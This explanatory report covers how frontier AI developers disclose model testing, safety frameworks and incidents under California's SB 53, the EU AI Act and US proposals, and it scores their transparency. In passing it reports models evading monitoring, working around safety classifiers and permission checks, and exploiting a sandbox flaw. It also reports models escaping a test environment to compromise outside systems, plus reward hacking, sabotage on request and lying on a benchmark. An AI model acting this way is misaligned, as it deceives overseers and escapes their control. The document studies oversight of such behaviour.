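# What frontier AI developers and their overseers disclose to the public

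## Documents, oversight bodies and audiences

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They publish some facts about how they train, test and release their models, share others only with officials or with testers they have picked, and keep the rest private. The bodies that oversee them make similar choices about what to disclose of their own work.

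Laws need a more precise definition than "near the highest level". California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines frontier models by computing power. In the text held by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

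### The main documents

A safety framework is a developer's standing published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Both companies set thresholds, which are levels of capability that require extra safeguards.

A developer publishes a system card for a particular model to report the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Many people still use the older name, model card, and the two kinds of document overlap. Strictly, a model card describes the trained model, while a system card also covers the filters and other protections around it.

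SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model, with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and a way for the public to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer may put all of this in a system card, so there may be no separate document called a transparency report.

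An incident report describes something that went wrong, such as a model getting out of its test environment. Developers publish some of these reports and file others with an authority. The incidents that California developers must report are fairly extreme. They include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where someone is hurt as a result, and a model using deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An escape that hurts nobody may not have to be reported, and the public then depends on the developer to disclose it.

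The model card is the oldest of these forms. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) as a standard record that would let buyers, policymakers and other developers compare models, including on fairness. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, and others followed after the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where developers pledged to write them. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and found that most risk management was still voluntary. The EU's legal duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and on 29 September California's governor signed SB 53, which imposes legal duties from 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

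### Inside one system card

*A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) says that Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards to be a page or two long. Their original format had nine headings, from "model details" to "caveats and recommendations". Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) is more than 200 pages long. The two names refer to one model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks many requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to people and organisations it has vetted.

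| Part of the card | Pages | What Anthropic covers there |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 11–13 | Training data, crowd workers, usage policy, outside testing |
| Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | 14–44 | Help with chemical and biological weapons; automation of AI research |
| Cyber | 45–58 | Finding and exploiting software flaws; strength of the safeguards |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 59–76 | Harmful requests, child safety, self-harm, political bias, elections |
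| Agentic safety | 77–89 | Misuse of the model as an agent; malicious instructions hidden in its inputs |
| Alignment assessment | 90–138 | Deception, rule-breaking, evasion of oversight, conduct in internal use |
| Model welfare | 139–165 | The model's statements about its own circumstances and preferences |
| Capabilities | 166–205 | Scores on coding, science, office work and other benchmarks |
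| Appendix | from 206 | Interview questions and a blocklist for one benchmark |

The card opens with a four-page summary of its conclusions. Anthropic's framework sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The card reports that Anthropic judged the 5.1 model to have reached CB-1 but not CB-2, acknowledged "some uncertainty" about this judgment, and kept the biological safeguards it had put on the previous Fable.

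OpenAI explained more of its reasoning from test results to verdict in the cybersecurity section of its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Its framework defines "High" cyber capability as removing existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. OpenAI's staff concluded from past severe incidents that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and working consistently. They matched a benchmark to each skill. Earlier models had failed at least one (GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough), but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. OpenAI regards passing as necessary but not sufficient for High, so it said only that it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, and it switched on the safeguards. It also listed weaknesses in its tests. One benchmark covers only web applications, and OpenAI's engineers could run only 34 of its 40 challenges.

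When a developer discloses that much, an outsider can at least argue with the decision. That is harder when the developer weighs many results together. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a long commentary on the card for Anthropic's next model, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the company gathers data and then decides largely by feel, and he asked what higher score would have triggered CB-2. He still agreed with the biology decision.

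Anthropic publishes some unfavorable results about its models. The 5.1 model was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It was also among the best Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which the company took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. In fewer than 0.01% of the completions checked during monitoring of internal use, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. An outside partner saw it exploit a flaw in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated low in severity.

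The card gives much less detail about training data. One paragraph describes "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets and synthetic data from other models, and adds some assurances about the company's web crawler. It doesn't name any datasets or include quantities. Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in the corresponding part of the 5.2 card.

Nearly all the evidence in a card comes from the company selling the model. Anthropic says it ran most of the 5.1 evaluations in-house, and Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also do much of their testing internally. Test results may also be a poor guide to how a model behaves in ordinary use. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*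 (2026), the 5.2 models expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Model documentation has no common format. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) counted 947 different section names in the documents of five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Information about usage alone appeared under 97 names. Most of the sample comes from outside the frontier companies, so the count probably overstates how much their formats vary, though the paper also found that the documents of the five frontier models differed widely in scope and emphasis. OpenAI now publishes some cards, such as *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), as a set of linked web pages with a PDF alongside. Cards can also change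 after publication. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, and by 11 June it had added a changelog with corrections, including to figures that had the wrong model's name on them.

### Oversight bodies and outside evaluators

An oversight body is any body charged with checking a frontier developer. There are four kinds, and they differ in what they can demand.

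A regulator has legal powers over the company. In California, the Office of Emergency Services has part of this role. Under SB 53, it receives and reviews developers' incident reports, and may decide by regulation which federal reporting rules a developer can follow instead of the state's.

Government testing institutes examine models themselves. The best known, the UK AI Security Institute, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it. The institute works by agreement with developers and has no power to license or block models.

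Legislative committees usually examine bills and question witnesses in public. When a California State Assembly committee considered SB 53, its published analysis described the bill as a light-touch measure that relied on transparency and as "much narrower than its predecessor", SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024.

The last kind of oversight body is inside the company, either a board of directors or a trust with some say over the board. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. Developers also have internal review groups below board level. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results with the company's leadership, and the GPT-5.3-Codex card gives their conclusion on earlier models' cyber capability in one sentence.

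Outside evaluators are independent organisations that a developer lets examine a model or an incident. They have expertise but no authority. The developer decides whom to invite and which version to hand over. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested the 5.1 and 5.2 models for Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, the early version of 5.2 that METR received was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

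Some testers assess models without an invitation. Gray Swan, a start-up, tests models from many developers and publishes the results. It says it pays for these public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, relaying a TechCrunch report, gives Gray Swan's rates of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring without doing the task) as 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan has developed other tests with Nvidia, a chipmaker that also makes models, but Nvidia's models were among the worst on this measure, so favouritism is not an obvious worry there.

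### Three audiences

Information about a model can go to the public, to an authority in confidence, or to a few chosen testers. Safety frameworks and system cards are public, but they are not necessarily written with everyone in mind. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) records the concern that such documents serve practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs.

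The public learns much less when developers disclose information confidentially to an authority. Incident reports that developers file with California's Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the state's Public Records Act, so a journalist or resident cannot get them through a records request.

Testers chosen by the developer often learn the most, because they get access to the model itself and can find things the developer missed. Under SB 53, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so it does not yet require a transparency report. The public learns what the testers found through the developer's card or, if their agreement allows it, through the testers' own report, and the two accounts can differ. Mowshowitz reports that, a few days before he wrote, METR had published an estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor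 of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He argued that, given this estimate, Anthropic could not be confident that its new model was below its threshold for automating AI research. METR's figure concerned a different, internal model, which weakens the argument somewhat, though he considers the two models reasonably close in capability.

Developers can publish information about a model before most people can use it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 to a limited set of organisations first, and kept its most powerful cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Anyone could still read that OpenAI had placed Astra at the "critical" level for cybersecurity.

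### From training to a hearing

A developer normally publishes nothing about a specific model while training it. Its safety framework already applies, and SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer once it starts a large enough training run, but the transparency report is not due until deployment. Months later, the model card includes whatever the developer chooses to disclose about the training.

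Disclosures about internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company whether or not outsiders ever get it, usually go to officials. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The redacted public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also has sections on which unreleased models it covers and on the review a model goes through before internal use begins.

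Developers publish more documents at release than at any other stage. They publish the system card, which also serves as the transparency report where the law requires one, and usually a shorter announcement for customers. Release documents sometimes disclose facts about internal use for the first time. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reported a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, Sol.

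An incident can happen at any stage, including before release. In July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models escaped a controlled environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face. Developers must report incidents that meet California's definition to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From January 2027 the agency must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary that pools the incidents and removes names. More specific information reaches the public only if the developer or someone else publishes it. Incidents can also affect later documents. In 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", which it attributed in the 5.1 card to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how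 models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

Hearings follow the political calendar, so one may fall before a release or long after an incident. The developer's witness normally submits a written statement, which the committee posts, and then answers questions aloud. Lawmakers can follow up with questions for the record (called questions on notice in Australia), which the witness answers in writing. The statements, testimony and written answers are ordinarily public, though the written answers can take weeks to appear and a committee may hear sensitive matters in private.

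## What laws and codes require developers to disclose

Many of these documents began as voluntary practice, and the laws that now require some of them are recent. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already bind developers, but the European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Congress has introduced bills but not yet enacted any. Legal texts are good evidence of what companies must disclose but weaker evidence of what they do disclose, because a company may publish far more than the law requires or interpret its duty narrowly.

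### Safety frameworks under SB 53

SB 53 deals with one kind of danger, which the statute calls catastrophic risk. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

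- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage, nor does harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. The definition also excludes discrimination, privacy and the effects of chatbots on individual users. A developer may discuss these in a system card, but SB 53 does not require this.

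Only large frontier developers, those above the $500 million revenue threshold, must write a safety framework, publish it on their websites and comply with it. The statute lists ten topics for the framework, including how the company sets capability thresholds, what safeguards apply when a model crosses one, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects the weights of unreleased models, and how it manages risks from internal use, such as a model getting around oversight.

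The company must describe its approach to each topic, but the statute sets no thresholds and names no tests. Because each company must follow the framework it wrote, a company with a cautious framework has a heavier legal duty than one with a loose framework.

Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year. If a company makes a material modification, a term the statute doesn't define, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It doesn't need anyone's approval or have to announce the change in advance, so the public may not learn of a weaker commitment until a month after the company adopted it.

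A company can also have more than one framework. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, instead of offering its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as the legal document. She describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Gallagher writes as a critic, for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on corporate AI commitments.

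If she is right, Anthropic's most detailed promises are not enforceable under SB 53. She may be wrong, because the statute defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that description whatever Anthropic calls it.

### The transparency report

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the developer's website address, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the other steps they took under their framework.

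These requirements are modest. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to disclose a model's size, the computing power used to train it, its benchmark scores or its training data. A separate California law covers training data. In Anthropic's card for the 5.1 models, the chapters on model welfare and general capabilities run to nearly 70 pages, and SB 53 requires almost none of that material.

The Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in its findings, but the act contains no template. The hundreds of differently named headings that Mamirov and colleagues counted could therefore continue under the law. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must explain the redactions as far as they can.

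The act does not define a substantial modification, so it can be hard to tell when a report is due. Each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

A case from February 2026 shows why the definition matters. Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, and the updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, a Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and that Google had done further safety evaluations before launch. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the newer model, which would mean people used a new frontier model for seven days before Google published its documentation.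 Google's account does not confirm this. Even if Deep Think did run on the older model, a jump of more than 50 points might count as a substantial modification, depending on how Google's framework defines the term.

### Incident reports and who can read them

Developers must report theft of model weights that leads to injury, certain deceptive behaviour by a model, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and any harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises. They have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. They may send the 24-hour warning about an imminent danger to the police or another public safety agency.

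The report can be short. The state's form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. It doesn't have to include the cause of the incident or what the company has changed since. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

Staff at the Office of Emergency Services read these reports. That office or the Attorney General may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Legislature exempted the reports from the Public Records Act because, it said, releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption covers only the state's copy, so a developer can still publish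 its own account.

The rules for internal-use assessments are stricter. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries that large developers submit, and the clause that lets officials forward incident reports does not mention these summaries. A state legislator might therefore have to ask a company what it told California about its unreleased models.

Officials can also learn of problems from employees. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing staff who work on critical safety risks for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The list of protected recipients does not include journalists or the public.

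### Penalties

A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It commits a violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance. Only the Attorney General can sue. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, including the basic transparency report and incident reports, but the penalty clause does not cover them. It is unclear from the text whether each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate violation.

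Gallagher argues that the sums are too small to deter anyone, noting that OpenAI's valuation was $730 billion. Money is probably the weaker part of the threat, because a lawsuit would also bring internal documents before a court, and a ruling against the company would put on record that it had broken its own safety policy.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, and treated it as "High" for cybersecurity as a precaution. OpenAI describes the resulting safeguards mostly as protections against human attackers: the model refuses harmful requests, a two-stage system monitors conversations, reviewers act against suspicious accounts, and heavy users of the riskier functions must verify their identity.

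Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, explains that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also requires safeguards at this level to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. Because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, such a lapse could now violate state law.

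OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified in the system card that the extra safeguards apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability, according to OpenAI's proxy tests and its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

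People disagree about what the framework meant before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same conclusion. Calvin has an interest in a strong reading of the law, since the Senate's analysis of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists Encode among the bill's three sources. OpenAI has an interest too, and it published its clarification in the same document that announced the model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled the question before the release even if the rules were unclear.

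The other disagreement is about the model's long-range autonomy. OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to measure this, and its card contains evidence on both sides. In simulated network attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI wrote that the model's runs suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project added that the company's previous, weaker model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. But GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that Irregular, an outside security company, used to test planning and recovery from errors.

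Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, tested something closer to the purpose of the disputed safeguards. It told the model to sabotage another model through fine-tuning, and the model's mean score was 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo also found low rates of covert deception. Its tasks were short and asked for sabotage, so they don't show that the model would attempt it unprompted or avoid detection. But the results make it harder to argue that there was no risk for the safeguards to address.

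OpenAI's defence that its framework was ambiguous is stronger against a charge of making misleading statements than against a charge of failing to follow the framework. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The act has no matching exception for failing to follow a framework, so on that charge a court would have to decide what the framework required. If OpenAI's clarification changed the framework's meaning, it might count as a material modification, and OpenAI would have had to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days. If the clarification only restated the original meaning, OpenAI did not have to publish anything more.

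California has not publicly answered any of this. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Gallagher, writing after March 2026, mentions no state action and notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released. An investigation could stay private for a long time, but a lawsuit for penalties would ordinarily be public.

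The same commitment came up again in July, when Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal deployment.

Other developers have interpreted their rules similarly. Gallagher recounts that xAI published a framework in August 2025 under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force. Today, xAI could face a penalty for the same conduct if the framework were the one it published to comply with the law and a court rejected the exception for coding models.

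### What the EU requires, and for whom

Most of the disclosures the EU's AI Act requires go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation and hand it over on request. The documentation covers the model's architecture and number of parameters, how the provider trained and tested it, where the data came from, and the computing power and energy involved. The provider must also give companies that build products on the model separate information about what it can and can't do. Openly licensed models are exempt from both duties unless they pose systemic risk.

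The public is entitled to much less. Providers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, following the AI Office's template. SB 53 does not require such a summary, and few American developers voluntarily disclosed much of this information.

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will, and the Commission must publish a list of these models. Providers must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

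The Act leaves the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and others must show it in another adequate way. When the Code opened for signature, Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Signatories to that chapter must give the AI Office their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. They must also submit a Model Report, roughly equivalent to the risk sections of a system card, by the time they put the model on the market. The AI Office receives both documents essentially unredacted. Signatories have to publish a summarised version only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

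Gallagher treats the Code's obligations as similar to those in California and New York. This comparison is fair for the duty to have a framework, but it overstates the Code's duty to publish one.

The Code also sets stricter deadlines than SB 53 for reporting incidents. A signatory has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harms to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports are confidential.

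Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself (with access to source code if needed), order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, the maximum fine is far higher than California's.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the Commission has used these powers. It does not have to announce its requests to providers for documents, and the Act protects the replies as confidential. For the first year, the Commission had promised to work with signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment rather than treat them as being in breach. That policy is consistent with the Commission having made few requests, but also with it having made many in private.

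### Public and confidential items compared

The table covers the two regimes already in force. "Public" means anyone can read the information. "Confidential" means only an authority receives it, sometimes only on request. Under SB 53, the rows on frameworks, risk assessments, outside evaluators and internal use apply only to large developers. EU entries marked "Code" apply to companies that have signed the safety and security chapter.

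| Information | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Confidential; public summary where needed for systemic risk (Code) |
| Reasons for a material change to the framework | Public, within 30 days | Confidential (Code) |
| Release date, kinds of output, intended uses | Public | Confidential, on request |
| Results of risk assessments for a released model | Public, in summary | Confidential; public summary where needed for systemic risk (Code) |
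| Involvement of outside evaluators | Public | Confidential (Code) |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Not required | Confidential, on request |
| Computing power and energy used in training | Not required | Confidential, on request |
| Summary of training content | Not required by SB 53 | Public |
| That a model has crossed the compute threshold | Not required | Notified to the Commission, which publishes a list |
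| Risks from internal use | Confidential, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Not required as a separate filing |
| Serious incidents | Confidential; pooled yearly summary from 2027 | Confidential |

Californian law requires developers to tell the public more about risk than European law does, but European law gives regulators more information for checking what developers say. A developer that operates in both places must provide both sets of information. Someone who reads a risk summary in a Californian transparency report still cannot compare it with the technical file in Brussels, because that file is not public.

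### New York and Illinois

California's governor presented SB 53 as a model for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed within three months, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer to the Californian law. Her office said at the time that large developers would have to publish information about their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. It also said that penalties would be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services would oversee developers and report every year.

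New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News (October 2026) and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The act doesn't require developers to publish anything before it takes effect, though a company may well change its documents early to prepare.

Illinois lawmakers have also taken up a bill on frontier developers, SB 315. If it becomes law, Congress could override it, along with the laws in New York and California, by passing a statute that preempts state rules on AI.

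### Proposals in Congress

In September 2026, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford put forward a disclosure bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, would enforce it against certain AI companies. WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency* reports that the senators have introduced it as the AI Systems Transparency Act.

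The bill would require companies to disclose what data their models collect, their safeguards for children and adults, and their measures against misuse and dangerous operation. They would have to update these disclosures when they release a new model or substantially change an existing one. The bill covers both closed and open-source models.

The bill's approach to disclosure treats people mainly as users who may be harmed by a product, while California's SB 53 is about disasters that may affect people who have never used one. In an earlier letter published by Senator Katie Britt's office, the same four senators called system cards and similar reports "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models". Such a label would tell a parent about child-safety measures, which SB 53 leaves to the company's discretion.

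A House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would also have the FTC set and enforce disclosure rules. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the bill would cover any model that poses significant risks to security, civil rights or public health, has more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, or took more than 10^26 operations to train. A popular model could therefore be covered even if its training compute fell below SB 53's threshold. Unlike the Senate proposal, the House bill exempts fully open-source models.

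Other members of the House want outside checks on what developers report. The 22 July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has "Independent Evaluation" and "Reporting" in its full title. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill, which would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports. SB 53 only requires a large developer to state how far outsiders were involved, so a developer could lawfully report no outside involvement if that were consistent with its framework.

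The FRONTIER Act is one part of a broader draft by the same two members. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that the draft also contains incident reporting and whistleblower protections and would override state laws on model development for three years.

That override is a serious obstacle to agreement, because a federal law could remove disclosures that the public already receives. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. Gallagher notes that in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. Under that plan, Californians would probably lose the legal right to read a developer's framework and get nothing equivalent.

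A Senate draft reported in September would also override state laws, but give the federal government more power in exchange. Stan (2026), relaying a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, says negotiators want AI companies to owe a duty of care and the government to have the power to block unsafe models. A regulator with that power would need detailed information from developers, though it might receive most of it in confidence.

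None of these proposals is law. The Coons–Britt bill has bipartisan backing, but Semafor reported that the only viable option before 2027 was another AI safety bill, still in preparation, from Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. The senators had not released the draft to the public, but frontier developers and advocacy groups were already commenting on it.

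## Scoring studies of what developers disclose

Researchers have compared many companies' documents against a common checklist to see what the companies publish in practice. The best-known effort is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team from Stanford, Princeton and MIT started in October 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks, so the index covers frontier developers and also companies with much smaller models. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025.

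### How the index works

Companies get one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators they satisfy. Thirty-four "upstream" indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour, computing power and money. Thirty concern the model itself, including its design, test results, safeguards and release. The remaining 36 "downstream" indicators concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model, what the company forbids users to do and how it handles misuse. All indicators count equally, so a company gets the same credit for publishing its terms of use as for publishing the computing power it used in training.

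Each indicator has a written standard. To earn the point for training compute, for example, a company has to give a figure accurate to one significant digit and explain how it measured the compute. For some indicators, the researchers also accept a reason for missing information, such as a contract that forbids disclosure or a cloud provider that holds the data.

For the 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 companies and asked each to report on its flagship model as of May 2025. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. They had four weeks to answer all 100 questions and could request up to two more weeks. The researchers compiled reports themselves for six other companies that they considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. For these reports, they used only material that the companies had published, such as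 websites, model cards, papers and regulatory filings.

The researchers also ran an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, over the same sources for these six companies. On average, for each company, it missed information the humans had found on eight indicators and found additional information on 13. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't. People reviewed its findings and decided every score.

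Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Every company, including those that had not written a report, then received its draft scores and had a week to make a first reply. Many went on to exchange long emails or hold meetings with the team. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and final scores were 9.71 points higher than the drafts. Almost a quarter of the average final score therefore came from this stage, which favours companies whose staff have time to contest their scores.

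The team declared that the Stanford centres behind the index have partnerships with Google and IBM, and that Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. Wan and colleagues say the partnerships did not affect the results. They also published each company's report, so outsiders can check the reasoning behind the scores.

### The December 2025 scores

The 13 companies averaged 40.69 out of 100, compared with averages of 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, scored 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, and xAI tied for last place with 14.

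The three leaders are not at the frontier. IBM estimated that its Granite model cost about $10 million to build, a small sum for this industry. All three sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it.

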